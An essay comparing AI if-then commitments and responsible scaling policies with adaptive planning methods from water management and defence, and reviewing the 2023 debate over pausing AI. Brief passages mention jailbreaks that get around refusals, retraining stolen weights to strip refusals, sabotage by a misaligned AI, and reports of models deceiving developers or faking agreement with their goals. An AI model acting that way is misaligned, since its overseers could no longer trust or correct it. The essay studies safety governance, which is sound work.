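# If-then commitments in AI safety, read as adaptive pathways

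## What an if-then commitment is and what an adaptive pathway is

An if-then commitment is a promise or rule that if an artificial intelligence (AI) model has a stated capability, stated safeguards must be in place. If the safeguards are not ready, the developer holds the model back until they are. Two AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, published the first such policies in late 2023, and others followed. Dynamic adaptive policy pathways, or DAPP, is a planning method from water management. Planners map out alternative sequences of actions, such as ways to protect a coast, and move from one action to the next when the conditions they monitor reach agreed values. People use each approach to prepare for a change whose timing they cannot predict, when preparing takes time and money and a wrong guess in either direction has serious consequences.

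### The commitment and its standard example

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) is the standard explanation of the idea. Holden Karnofsky wrote it for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute, after helping to develop the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. He is married to the president of Anthropic and discloses a financial interest, through his spouse, in both Anthropic and OpenAI. The paper is therefore a proponent's account, though Karnofsky is frank about what the idea cannot do.

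Karnofsky's definition of an if-then commitment has two parts. The first is that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place. The second is a promise to delay the model's deployment or further development if necessary to have the safeguards ready in time. A company can adopt such a commitment voluntarily, or a regulator can impose it. Karnofsky (2024) used the same form in a second Carnegie paper that December.

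Karnofsky's main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to make such weapons, and fewer still also want to. An AI model that could act as an expert adviser to anyone with access to it would remove much of that protection. The commitment therefore needs a capability threshold, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire. He sets it at the ability to interactively guide a malicious person so that they have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He suggests more than 10 percent as a substantial chance, and he has in mind someone with a college education and moderate means but no deep knowledge of the field. He does not specify how much damage counts as catastrophic.

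Once a model has this ability, the developer may offer the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from getting such advice. The developer must also store the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that define the model, where a terrorist is highly unlikely to obtain them.

The second duty is needed because the first achieves little without it. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but users have found patterns of dialogue, known as jailbreaks, that get around the refusals. Even if a company solved that problem completely, anyone with a copy of the weights could still retrain the model to remove the refusals. This is also a reason not to publish the weights of a model above the threshold, although Karnofsky treats that as an open question because open models also bring large benefits.

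A developer that cannot meet both duties should not deploy or even store the model until it can. Karnofsky adds that in practice this probably means pausing development at the first warning signs, before the model reaches the threshold.

Much of the proposal's appeal comes from placing no new burden on models below the threshold. People can sign the same commitment without first agreeing on when, or whether, the dangerous capability will arrive. Those who expect it next year can count on strong safeguards soon, while those who expect it in thirty years, or never, can count on little more than having to run some tests. A company that expects models with the capability in a certain number of years also knows by when its security staff and safeguards have to be ready.

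The tests are a weak point. Nobody can responsibly run the ideal experiment, which would give novices an AI model and basic equipment and count how many succeeded in making and releasing a weapon. Researchers can replace the weapon with a harmless proxy, but such trials are slow and expensive. At the time of Karnofsky's paper, most testing was much simpler, such as questions about biology and chemistry. These tasks are easier than making and releasing a weapon, so a model that does badly on them is probably far from the threshold, but one that does well may or may not have reached it.

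Karnofsky also limits the commitments to preventable risks where harm would come in a small number of discrete catastrophes. When harm accumulates through many small incidents, he thinks noticing and reacting may work better than committing in advance.

### The company frameworks

When Karnofsky wrote, he judged that even the best models had not yet reached the threshold in his example. By then, sixteen companies had announced that they would set thresholds for severe risk and, in the extreme case, would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Three companies had already published detailed frameworks.

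Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 2026, has a table of four capability thresholds: help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, help with novel ones, the capacity of a misaligned AI system for sabotage in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research. For each threshold, the table lists what Anthropic plans to do itself and what it recommends to the whole industry. For known weapons, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its existing protections, including automated filters on the model's inputs and outputs and controls against theft. Under the matching recommendation, a developer should argue convincingly that neither use of its products nor theft of its weights will make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Karnofsky's two duties are easy to recognise here, but since a rewrite in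 February 2026, Anthropic no longer promises to follow the industry-wide recommendations regardless of what its competitors do.

The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels, High and Critical. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI uses them to track three areas (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and must secure a system rated High before deploying it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum commentary on that version, says that a High rating in biology and chemistry requires security controls, as well as safeguards against misuse if outsiders will use the model. It also says that the responses to Critical capabilities were still unspecified.

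That gap now matters in practice. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra was the first to reach the Critical level in any area, in this case cybersecurity, and that this required stronger safeguards. Two weeks earlier, Constantin (2026) had reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework itself.

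Google DeepMind calls its policy the Frontier Safety Framework and its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The first version, from 2024, which Karnofsky reviewed, defined the thresholds (the "if") but did not fix the response to each one (the "then"). It listed security and deployment measures at several levels of strictness, and the company would decide case by case which level to apply. The company intended to match measures to thresholds in a later version.

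### Planning under deep uncertainty

Deep uncertainty exists when the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, how a system works or how likely its possible futures are. A fair coin toss is uncertain in a milder sense, because everyone can agree on the probability of heads. Nobody can assign such probabilities to the sea level at a given town in 2100, because it depends on future emissions and on how ice and oceans respond to them. The consequences for the town also depend on how many people have moved there by then.

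At first sight, AI looks like the same kind of case. Karnofsky's open questions include how large the risks are, which risks the frameworks have left out, how to tell whether a model has a dangerous capability, and how to tell whether a safeguard is good enough. Besides these gaps in knowledge, people still disagree about how soon any of it will matter.

Planners often predict and then act. An engineer takes the best available forecast of sea level, adds a margin and builds a dike to that height. If the forecast was too low, the dike fails early, and if it was too high, the town has paid for a higher dike than it needed. Forecasts also change while a plan is in force. When new national climate scenarios came out in the Netherlands in 2006, officials had to update strategic plans based on the old ones. Planners can instead look for a single design that does tolerably well across many scenarios,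 but it can also fail if the real future lies outside all of them.

The alternative is to monitor and then adapt. The planner first asks how much sea-level rise the dike can withstand. The answer depends on the dike, the land behind it and the protection the town wants, and hardly at all on forecasts. The planner then uses scenarios to estimate the range of years in which the sea might reach that level, decides what to do if it does, and monitors the sea level. Karnofsky's example follows the same order. Its threshold describes a model without specifying a year, and forecasts matter only when a company schedules its work on the safeguards.

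### The seven steps of DAPP

In 2013, Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, a group of Dutch water and policy researchers, presented DAPP, which combines two earlier planning methods and now has seven steps. They treat a plan as a series of actions over time, each of which may eventually stop being good enough. For example, a town's dike might give enough protection only until the sea has risen by half a metre (all figures for the town are made up).

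1. Planners and the people affected describe the town and its defences, agree on what counts as success, and list what they are unsure about. Success needs something measurable with a target attached, for instance a maximum number of floods per century. The uncertainties go into a set of scenarios, in some of which the sea rises slowly and in others fast.

2. They examine how the present defences hold up and look for the condition under which these no longer meet the target. For the dike, that is half a metre of sea-level rise, its adaptation tipping point. The scenarios then supply the timing, which might be 2050 if the sea rises fast and 2090 if it rises slowly.

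3. They collect other possible actions and find the tipping point of each in the same way. A higher dike might serve up to one metre of rise, and a storm barrier across the river mouth up to two. Actions that would do little good drop out here.

4. They join the remaining actions into pathways. The town could raise the dike first and build the barrier later, or build the barrier straight away. Planners usually draw the pathways together as a diagram that resembles a metro map, with transfer stations where the plan can switch from one action to another. They compare the pathways on cost, on side effects and on the options each leaves open. An early barrier costs a great deal and may turn out to be unnecessary. Raising the dike is cheaper, but if the sea rises fast the town will soon pay for the barrier as well.

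5. They choose the pathways they prefer and write the plan. Suppose the town decides to raise the dike now and keep the barrier as a long-term option. It then needs a preparatory action, such as keeping new houses off the land where the barrier would meet the shore. It also needs signposts to track, sea level being the obvious one, and for each signpost a trigger, the value at which work on the next action must start. A barrier may take twenty years to design and build, so the trigger has to lie well below the one metre at which the raised dike stops being enough.

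6. They carry out the first actions and the preparatory ones, and set up the monitoring. The barrier stays on paper.

7. They monitor, and they start, change, stop or expand actions according to what they find. A signal need not lead straight to construction. It can also prompt more research, further preparation or a fresh look at the whole plan.

Planners can start without a computer model. They often work through the first five steps roughly, using expert judgement, and calculate afterwards. The choice of pathway depends on who bears the costs and how much they value keeping options open, so the method does not yield one correct pathway. A shipping company and a farmer behind the same dike may well want different ones.

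An if-then commitment resembles a single switch in the town's plan: when a given condition is reached, a given measure must be working. The town also has a target for judging when an action is no longer good enough, and another action to turn to when that happens. It has checked whether today's choice rules out a later one, allowed time for construction, and arranged for someone to read the gauge. Karnofsky's example covers part of this, since companies prepare safeguards ahead of time and slow down before the threshold. But if the safeguards aren't ready, the only further step is to wait. The remaining questions are how much of the rest of such a plan the AI frameworks contain, and whether any missing parts cause problems.

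## What the commitments share with defence and climate planning

The method behind the town's plan developed from work for the US Army. In the late 1980s, in an exercise called Army 21, Army planners tried to foresee how the Army would need to fight up to thirty years later. They projected current trends forward and planned for the world that would result. Analysts at RAND, a nonprofit research organisation with a centre that works for the Army, thought trends were a poor guide over so long a period. The end of the Cold War then made them a poor guide to the next few years as well. The analysts proposed starting from the assumptions in the Army's existing plans, which the Army could know.

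### Assumptions and signposts

*Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes a five-step method. Planners first list a plan's assumptions and pick out the important ones, those that would force a significant change of plan if they proved false. Dewar's 2002 book of the same name calls these "load-bearing".

The planners then ask which important assumptions are vulnerable, meaning that a plausible event within the planning period, even an unlikely one, would make them false. The Army had long assumed that it would keep large forces in Europe, and Dewar and colleagues list several events that could have ended that presence, from an enemy conquering Europe to the Europeans asking the Army to leave. The threat in fact disappeared, which they admit would not have seemed the most plausible of the possibilities beforehand.

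To find such events for Army 21, the team asked sixteen colleagues at RAND, almost half of them serving officers, to imagine they had just woken from a thirty-year sleep. They had to work out what the Army was now for by asking no more than ten yes-or-no questions about the world. The team treated the questions as a list of changes that experts thought possible, and matched them against the Army's assumptions.

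The other three steps produce signposts, shaping actions and hedging actions. A signpost, in this first version, is an event or threshold that clearly indicates that an assumption is becoming more or less vulnerable. A shaping action is meant to control whether the assumption fails, and a hedging action prepares the organisation in case it does. Dewar's book gives the example of someone with an unreliable car and a dinner date. Taking the car to a garage is a shaping action, and asking a neighbour beforehand whether you could borrow theirs is a hedging action.

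One of the Army's assumptions was that its long-range weapons would stay effective. Signposts for this assumption were fairly easy to choose, because a rival would have to demonstrate countermeasures before fielding them, and the usual delay between the two gave a rough schedule. The main shaping action was to fund research on defeating the countermeasures. Another assumption, that the Army would keep a leading role in maintaining world stability, was much harder to monitor. Participants in an Army workshop tried to name a single incident that would clearly show the assumption had failed, but could not.

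Dewar and colleagues also give a test for whether an action can wait. If planners expect a warning, they wait only if it will give them enough time to carry out the action. If they expect no warning, they ask whether they could still act quickly enough after the assumption had failed. If not, they should consider acting now.

AI developers' plans have load-bearing assumptions too. A company that releases a model with ordinary protections assumes that the model cannot guide a novice through making a weapon. Tests for dangerous capabilities are the signposts for that assumption, and security work done ahead of time is a hedging action. Removing weapons-related material from the training data would be a shaping action, since it is meant to keep the assumption true. Karnofsky mentions this option but doubts that developers could find all the relevant material, or remove it without making the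 model worse at biology and chemistry in general. His commitment is mostly a hedge, since it allows the developer to build a model with the capability if the safeguards are ready.

Dewar and colleagues concede that nobody can prove a planning method's worth in the short term, or by following one plan for years without another to compare it with, so they settle for asking whether planners find theirs useful. Dewar later offered a few cases, including a manufacturer whose plans in late 2000 assumed continued economic growth. His team pointed this out, but the market turned down before the company had fully considered that possibility. He counts this as a partial success because the company was less surprised than it would otherwise have been, though it was hardly better prepared.

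### Adding the trigger

In Assumption-Based Planning, a signpost warns managers that they need to act or replan. Planners may have some actions in reserve by then, but the method does not require them to decide in advance how to respond to each signpost. In 2001, Walker, Rahman and Cave explicitly linked signposts to planned responses in an approach they called adaptive policymaking. Kwakkel and Haasnoot (2019) write in *Supporting DMDU* that, under this approach, policymakers should take only urgent actions that they will not regret later, and postpone the rest. They should add a monitoring system to this basic policy and specify beforehand how they will respond when it detects particular trigger values.

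This splits the older idea of a signpost into the separate signpost and trigger in the town's plan. The pairing is a little older than 2001, since RAND's *Adaptive Policies, Policy Analysis, and Civil Aviation Policymaking* (1997) already combined monitoring with triggers for contingency plans. The draft also called for limits to the validity of the analysis behind a policy, beyond which policymakers should reassess the policy itself.

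In *Adapt or Perish*, Walker (2015) explains how planners can prepare a response in advance. They may commission studies, do the engineering design, or work out the political support and funding, then put the results away until a trigger occurs. They also monitor both whether the original assumptions hold and whether the plan is achieving its goals. An airport's planners, for example, would track whether traffic was growing as assumed and whether passenger delays were acceptable.

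Of all the ideas in this history, the trigger with a prepared response is the closest to an if-then commitment.

### From tipping points to pathways

*Using adaptation tipping points to prepare for climate change* (Kwadijk, Haasnoot and colleagues, 2010) starts with the tipping points of existing Dutch policy on flood defence, drinking water and the protection of Rotterdam harbour. Climate studies usually start with scenarios of the future climate and then work out their effects.

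By 2012 Haasnoot and others were arranging possible responses to a tipping point into sequences, which they called adaptation pathways. The following year, Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) combined these with adaptive policymaking in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (DAPP). They thought the two approaches partly overlapped and partly complemented each other. Adaptive policymaking supplied the planning process, with its signposts, triggers and kinds of action, and adaptation pathways supplied a way to analyse the order of actions and see which early choices would rule out later ones. They tried the combination on a real decision about the Rhine delta and described this as a first source of evidence for it. By then water authorities were already using related adaptive plans on the Thames estuary and in the Dutch delta.

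Haasnoot and colleagues trace the underlying attitude back to the philosopher John Dewey, who argued in 1927 that policies should be treated as experiments. They also credit David Collingridge, who argued in 1980 that people cannot know the side effects of a technology while it is still under development, so they should monitor it extensively and prefer decisions that they can correct.

The approaches still differ despite their union. Kwakkel and Haasnoot place Assumption-Based Planning and adaptive policymaking at one end of a range, where planners have a main plan and contingency actions that protect it. DAPP is at the other end, where planners have no main plan and instead choose a series of actions as the future unfolds. The AI commitments belong with the older methods, because the main plan is to keep developing and selling more capable models, and the safeguards are contingency actions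 that allow it to continue. Comparing the commitments with DAPP therefore holds them to a more demanding standard than the methods they most resemble would meet.

### Planning by capability

Defence planners in the early 2000s also developed a method with a confusingly similar vocabulary, called capabilities-based planning. In that method, a capability is something that an army or a government must be able to do, such as tracing an outbreak or shutting down a computer network. In an if-then commitment, a capability is something that people worry an AI model may be able to do.

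In capability-based planning, planners imagine many different emergencies and ask what they would need to be able to do in each. They then prioritise abilities that would help in many of them. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with preparing for the most likely threat. An influenza pandemic topped the British government's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for a disease that people could spread without symptoms, so they worked poorly against COVID-19.

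The results still depend on which emergencies the planners imagine. The US Department of Homeland Security derived its 2007 Target Capabilities List from fifteen national scenarios, twelve of them about terrorism. Mengesha and colleagues argue that this skewed the list, and that the scenarios kept shaping it long after the threats had changed.

Like the adaptive methods, capabilities-based planning does not rely on one forecast. It lists what a government should be able to do, but on its own it does not include triggers, the conditions under which the government should start doing those things.

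### Where the AI commitments came from

Karnofsky's account of how the AI commitments began is useful because he took part. He and METR made the case for what they called responsible scaling policies, and Anthropic announced a policy under that name in September 2023. The British government included "responsible capability scaling" in the programme of its AI Safety Summit in November, and OpenAI published a trial version of its framework in December. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others used the term "if-then commitments" before Karnofsky did, in *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (October 2023). He says there was little discussion of such ideas before late 2023, though he points to a May 2023 paper by Toby Shevlane and others as an early proposal to test AI models for extreme risks.

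In its first policy, Anthropic divided AI systems into "AI safety levels", which it described as loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. A laboratory that works with a more dangerous organism has to follow stricter rules on equipment, procedures and access. Similarly, a more capable AI model would require stricter safety, security and operational measures.

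When Anthropic announced the policy, it noted that the biosafety system is relatively stable, while it expected to have to revise its own levels quickly as it learned. A second difference matters more here. A laboratory normally knows which organism it is about to handle, so it can have the right containment in place before the sample arrives, but an AI developer learns what a model can do by testing it after it has been at least partly trained. Biosafety levels provide graded rules but little help in deciding how to monitor a changing quantity or how early to start preparing. Planners had been writing about both problems since Army 21.

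Nothing in Karnofsky's paper suggests that anyone consulted the planning literature. None of its 46 notes refers to Assumption-Based Planning, adaptive policymaking or adaptation pathways. The paper does cite RAND, but for a study that found that the AI of early 2024 did not meaningfully increase the risk of a biological attack, and for guidelines on protecting model weights from theft. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both drew on those guidelines in their frameworks. The passages he quotes from the three companies' policies do not mention the planning literature either.

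This is fairly good evidence about Karnofsky's own paper and much weaker evidence about the companies. Corporate policies seldom list their intellectual sources, and Karnofsky says that his work on the idea had until then been mainly private discussion. The only documented borrowing here is the biosafety levels, though somebody in those discussions may well have known the planning literature.

### Four points of likeness

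If-then commitments most clearly resemble defence and climate plans in how they decide when to act. Kwakkel and Haasnoot describe adaptive planning as a shift from "planning in time to planning conditional on observed developments". A developer makes the same shift when it waits for a test result before adding safeguards. Part of this approach has a documented source in the biosafety levels, which also base a laboratory's duties on what it handles.

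Both also put off burdensome measures until they are needed. This lets water planners avoid paying for defences against a rise in sea level that may not happen. Karnofsky gives a slightly different reason. He wants to prepare for the risks without slowing new technology unnecessarily, and he cites no planner in support. Both approaches still require some early spending. Anthropic reported that several of its teams had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of meeting its next safety level in time. It was spending on preparation before any model had reached the threshold, much as the town pays to keep land free for a barrier it may never build.

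Neither kind of plan requires people to agree on a forecast. Haasnoot and colleagues say that a rough date for a tipping point is enough, such as forty to sixty years away. Karnofsky reaches a similar conclusion from the politics of AI, again with no sign that he drew on the planners' work. He hopes that people who disagree about timing can still accept the same rule.

Mengesha and colleagues raise a difficulty with this hope. People who no longer have to agree on a date may instead disagree about where to set the threshold, or about whether a model has crossed it. They point to climate negotiations, where this kind of uncertainty can block joint action, and to published AI thresholds, which differ substantially between developers. The objection has some force, because it was much easier for sixteen companies to promise to set thresholds than it would be for them to set the same ones. Still,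 a dispute over a threshold is at least partly about evidence that testers can collect now, while a dispute over dates may not be resolvable until those dates arrive.

Finally, adaptive policymaking and full if-then commitments both name the response in advance. The original Army method did not, and neither did Google DeepMind's first framework, which had thresholds without fixed responses. Biosafety levels, the documented ancestor of if-then commitments, also share this feature. Each level comes with its own list of precautions, and Anthropic's first policy had the same structure.

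These similarities do not require a common origin. People who face an expensive precaution, an unknown date and colleagues who disagree about both are quite likely to think of acting on a condition. A common origin would also have brought the planners' other tools, such as Dewar's comparison of warning time with the time an action takes, or the search for choices that close off later ones. Without evidence of borrowing, a tool's absence from the AI frameworks does not show that their writers considered and rejected it. They may never have come across it, or they may have worked out their own substitute.

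### An explicit link

By August 2026, Mengesha and colleagues at the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce and the University of Oxford had made the connection in print. They set out to apply planning under deep uncertainty to governments facing an AI crisis. They say if-then commitments "partially escape" reliance on prediction, and cite the 2013 DAPP paper for the idea of revisiting a plan at agreed signposts. Their main tool is Robust Decision Making, a related method in which analysts test possible measures against a wide range of futures.

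They also cite Karnofsky for the claim that if-then commitments were first proposed with nation states in mind, but his paper does not support this. It describes commitments that companies or regulators could use, and the first ones he reports were company policies, with regulation to follow once the practices had matured.

The complaint behind the proposal is still sound. When a model reaches a developer's threshold, the commitment requires the developer to act but does not specify what the government should do. New laws in the European Union, California and New York require companies to report serious incidents, but a report is of little use to an agency that cannot investigate or contain the incident. Mengesha and colleagues want governments to find out in advance which abilities they would need.

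Their method starts with a library of 28 scenarios in four classes: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, AI combined with biology, and AI combined with cyberattack. To get a varied set, they chose three yes-or-no questions for each class and looked for scenarios to fit every combination of answers. For the cyber scenarios, the questions are whether someone intends the harm, whether few or many people have access to the AI, and whether it acts without human approval. When several scenarios fitted one combination, they chose the more severe, and they gave no extra weight to likely scenarios.

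Raters assess 65 government capabilities against the scenarios. Each capability combines an action and a target, such as containing a model's deployment. For each capability in each scenario, a rater first answers three gating questions: whether the capability meets a need, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. The rater then scores its effectiveness and side effects from one to three. A government can apply different rules to the same ratings. A "no-regret" rule, for example, counts the scenarios in which a capability applies, scores at least two for effectiveness and avoids the worst score for side effects.

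The pilot covered only 13 of the 65 capabilities. The team rated them itself, and no capability had more than two ratings. By those ratings, governments would have to prepare 12 of the 13 in advance because they could not improvise them in time. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 at once. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. Under a rule that counted only decisive measures, however, containing deployment qualified in 32 percent of scenarios, more than any other capability, and mobilising institutions in 4 percent.

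The team is right to treat these rankings as tentative, since a few more raters could change them. The pilot is better evidence that a small group can build such a matrix than that any particular capability deserves funding. Filling in all 1,820 pairings with several raters each would take thousands of expert judgements.

Mengesha and colleagues also state that their method "does not specify triggers", which is what the AI commitments do best. They call this omission a deliberate choice and a real limit. A government that used the method would know which capabilities to hold, but would still need another way to decide when to start building the expensive ones. The AI companies have published conditions for action, but these commit nobody outside the company to do anything.

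## From fixed dates to capability conditions

In early 2023, before any AI company had published a capability threshold, the best-known proposal for limiting AI development was a six-month pause. Date-based proposals like this one set obligations that start, end or fall due on a calendar date, whatever AI can do by then. They come in three kinds, and an argument against one often doesn't apply to the others. A fixed-length pause starts immediately and lasts for a set time. An adoption deadline gives companies or governments until a certain day to write or agree on rules. A safeguard schedule sets target dates for finishing protective work, such as better security for model weights.

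Only the fixed-length pause competes with an if-then commitment, because both specify when developers should stop. A company can set a deadline for writing its thresholds and a schedule for the safeguards they require without giving up the thresholds.

### The six-month letter

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, proposed the pause on 22 March 2023 in an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). More than 31,000 people eventually signed it. They called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. Nine days later, in *FAQs about FLI's Open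 Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute explained that other AI research and the use of products already on the market could continue.

"Pause Giant AI Experiments", an open letter published in March 2023, did not name a capability that made that month the time to pause. OpenAI had recently written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and for the most advanced developers to limit how fast they increased their computing power. The signatories agreed and wrote, "That point is now." They argued that AI systems were becoming competitive with people at general tasks and that the laboratories were in an out-of-control race.

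The letter set loose conditions. The pause covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4, and the signatories wrote that developers should build powerful systems only once they were confident that the risks would be manageable. But the only number in the request was six months, and the letter had no rule for what should happen if the protocols were unfinished by then. The six months ended on 22 September 2023, and the laboratories had not paused. The institute marked the date with *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI* (2023).

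### The September debate

That same month, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted an online debate about pausing AI among people who all thought the technology was dangerous. The blogger Scott Alexander reported in his summary, *Pause For Thought* (2023), that the organisers could not find anyone to argue for the six-month pause, although many participants had signed the letter. By his account, they had signed to show support for one or another of the positions that the six-month pause was a compromise between, and nobody really wanted the compromise.

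One objection was that companies would need more than six months to prepare their next big training run anyway, so the pause might change nothing. Another was that it might do harm. Chips would keep improving during the pause, and companies could use all the improvement at once when it ended, which participants called a compute overhang. Progress would then come in a jump instead of gradually, giving developers less chance to find problems in simpler systems first. Less careful companies would also catch up, because the companies that cared most about safety would be the most likely to obey the pause.

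The benefit would be six more months for research on controlling AI. But that research goes better when researchers have advanced models to experiment on, which is a reason to save the six months for later.

The versions that people did defend tied the pause partly to an event instead of a fixed date. In what Alexander calls a surgical pause, the leading developers pause just before AI becomes dangerous, for as long as their lead allows. If China were two years behind, for example, Western developers could pause for slightly less than two years. David Manheim, another participant, wanted an agency to examine new models for signs of danger, and a pause could last until governments had set one up. Some participants wanted a total stop.

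The surgical pause is close to an if-then commitment, and a leading company could carry it out alone. Alexander also points out its main weakness, which is that nobody may know when AI is about to become dangerous or how large the lead is.

Two other participants worried about how a pause would end. Matthew Barnett thought it could last indefinitely, and pointed to supposedly temporary moratoria that became permanent, such as the one on above-ground nuclear tests. Nora Belrose instead expected progress in countries outside the pause to set a deadline for lifting it. Both worries apply equally to a pause that begins when a model reaches a threshold.

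### The case for conditions

In October 2023, three people who had worked on responsible scaling policies (RSPs) explained why they preferred capability conditions to fixed dates. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft its policy, wrote *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). Paul Christiano, who had been refining the idea and advocating for it, wrote *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023). At the end of the month, Karnofsky gave his position on a pause in *We're Not Ready* (2023).

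Christiano and Karnofsky both thought an immediate pause would be safer if the whole world agreed to it. Karnofsky's ideal pause would cover algorithms and the production of advanced chips as well as training runs. It would end only when developers could see how to go a little further at negligible risk, and with repeated stops it might last for decades. He doubted that campaigners would get this, and thought they might instead get a pause in only some countries, or a ban on large training runs while chips and algorithms kept improving. He was unsure whether such a partial pause would be better than none.

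The argument that emerges from these posts and the September debate has five premises:

1. People disagree about when AI will become dangerous.
2. A fixed-length pause will therefore probably come too early or too late.
3. People who disagree about the timing can still agree on a condition.
4. Developers can tell when a model meets the condition.
5. Somebody will act when it does.

The timing is disputed, and Manheim came away from the debate convinced that most of the disagreement was about predictions and very little about values. Uncertainty about timing can also be a reason to stop immediately. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within a few years at more than 10 percent, and thought that in that case nobody could realistically have adequate protections ready in time. Someone who accepts both estimates needs a further reason to wait for a threshold, and Karnofsky's was mainly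 that too few other people accepted them.

Later events give some support to the claim that the six-month pause would have been mistimed. It would have ended in September 2023, and Anthropic first applied ASL-3, its stricter protections against model theft and misuse for weapons, twenty months later, in May 2025. By that measure the pause would have come too early, but this is one company's threshold, and a pause would itself have changed the schedule.

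Starting early helps, however, when preparation is slow. Karnofsky warned that thieves could steal the weights of a model that seemed safe, and that new techniques could later make it more dangerous. A threshold would not help then if the model had been below it when its developer tested it. This is a good objection to waiting, but it barely supports the six-month version, since Karnofsky thought that adequate security could take years to build and that even decades might not be enough for the other preparations.

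If-then commitments appealed to Karnofsky mainly because people with different forecasts could agree on them. He hoped people could accept that developers should pause under certain conditions, and argue about the exact conditions afterwards, whether they thought the risks far-fetched, thought them real but manageable, or cared more about keeping the United States ahead. Hubinger added that companies and governments give up possible future gains more willingly than present ones.

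The same fact makes the agreement less impressive. Someone who expects no model to reach the threshold gives up nothing by accepting it, and may object if one does. In a comment on Hubinger's post, Adam Scholl quoted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that the company's policy "doesn't slow you down except where it's absolutely necessary". Scholl took this as evidence that Amodei liked such policies partly because they constrained the company so little.

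Some critics say that the conditions people would once have accepted have already been met. One commenter, Greg Colbourn, thought in October 2023 that AI had passed the point where development should stop. A later version of the complaint is that a commitment written in 2020 might well have required a pause if AI systems seemed to deceive their developers or fake agreement with their goals, and researchers have since reported behaviour of this kind. Nobody signed such a commitment, and it is easy to choose conditions with hindsight. But if people do get used to behaviour that would once have alarmed them, that is a reason to write the conditions down early.

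In 2023, researchers were already disputing whether developers can tell when a model meets a condition. Hubinger claimed that careful testers could reliably measure what a model would be able to do if it tried, though they could not yet measure what it would try to do. David Krueger replied that people keep finding new ways to get more out of existing models, and that a model connected to other tools can do more than it can alone. Hubinger conceded that his claim had probably been too strong. By 2026, Anthropic had also found its thresholds harder to apply than it had expected.

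A conditional pause and an open-ended one differ most when the evidence is unclear. Hubinger argued that anyone who wants a pause must have some condition for ending it, and should ask for that condition to go into a scaling policy. A commenter writing as aaguirre agreed that the institute's pause was to end only once someone had shown the risk was gone. But a scaling policy lets development continue until a test gives a reason to stop, while aaguirre's version keeps it stopped until the developer convinces outsiders that continuing is safe. Unless the scaling policy treats doubt as a reason to stop, an ambiguous test result would let development continue under that policy but not under aaguirre's pause.

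Critics have also described conditional pausing as racing to the brink and hoping to stop in time. The usual answer is to set the threshold well short of the danger. Christiano thought it well over 90 percent likely that Anthropic's first threshold would take effect before an irreversible catastrophe. But he agreed that people could reasonably object to calling a company "responsible" if it imposed a 1 percent risk of extinction on everyone else.

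Finally, somebody has to act on the commitment. Anthropic (2026) did apply the ASL-3 protections while still unsure whether its models had passed the threshold, but it considered the cost of those protections reasonable. A long pause would cost far more, and aaguirre argued that a company deciding for itself when to stop and restart faces the same competitive pressure that drives it to build larger models. Anthropic had hoped that evidence from its thresholds would also lead governments to act. Two and a half years later, it reported that this was not happening "organically as AI becomes more capable or crosses certain thresholds".

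Christiano estimated that a very good scaling policy, implemented well, might cut the risk tenfold, but explained in the comments that he was assuming international regulation too. One commenter found the figure wild, arguing that conditions would probably produce a pause of a few years at most, and that even a strong international treaty would only reduce the risk of catastrophe from about 60 to 50 percent. Christiano replied that a good policy would require a much longer pause if AI proved very hard to control, and that governments would be more willing to enforce one after seeing clear evidence of danger. They disagreed mostly about how long a pause would last once a condition had triggered it.

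The last of the five premises seems the weakest. Companies have shown that they will add affordable safeguards when a model approaches a threshold, but there is much less evidence that anyone will accept a long and expensive delay.

### Whether conditions displaced the pause

Some campaigners thought scaling policies were doing harm by drawing support away from a stop to all progress towards human-level AI. In October 2023, Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, and a co-author named only as Gabe wrote that many people in AI safety privately wanted such a stop but publicly endorsed scaling policies because these seemed more achievable. They argued that this let opponents tell politicians that even most safety experts did not want a stop. As an example, they said Amodei had used his company's policy to make a moratorium look like the most extreme version of an extreme position.

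They called this concealment lying, and several commenters objected. One pointed out that a person can want a minimum wage of $20 and campaign honestly for $15 because it is more likely to pass. Another wondered how many of the accused actually held the view they were supposedly hiding. Leahy and Gabe had complained about Christiano's silence in particular, but that month he and Karnofsky both said publicly that a well-designed global pause would be safer.

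The political part of the charge is harder to dismiss. Leahy and Gabe based it on their own conversations with investors, politicians and others. One would expect such evidence if they were right, but it does not show how much support shifted. Karnofsky himself saw a risk that governments would treat scaling policies as sufficient and hold off on stricter rules. He thought this risk was manageable if supporters kept saying that regulation was necessary. Christiano thought voluntary policies would make regulation easier, and wrote that he would otherwise have significant reservations about them.

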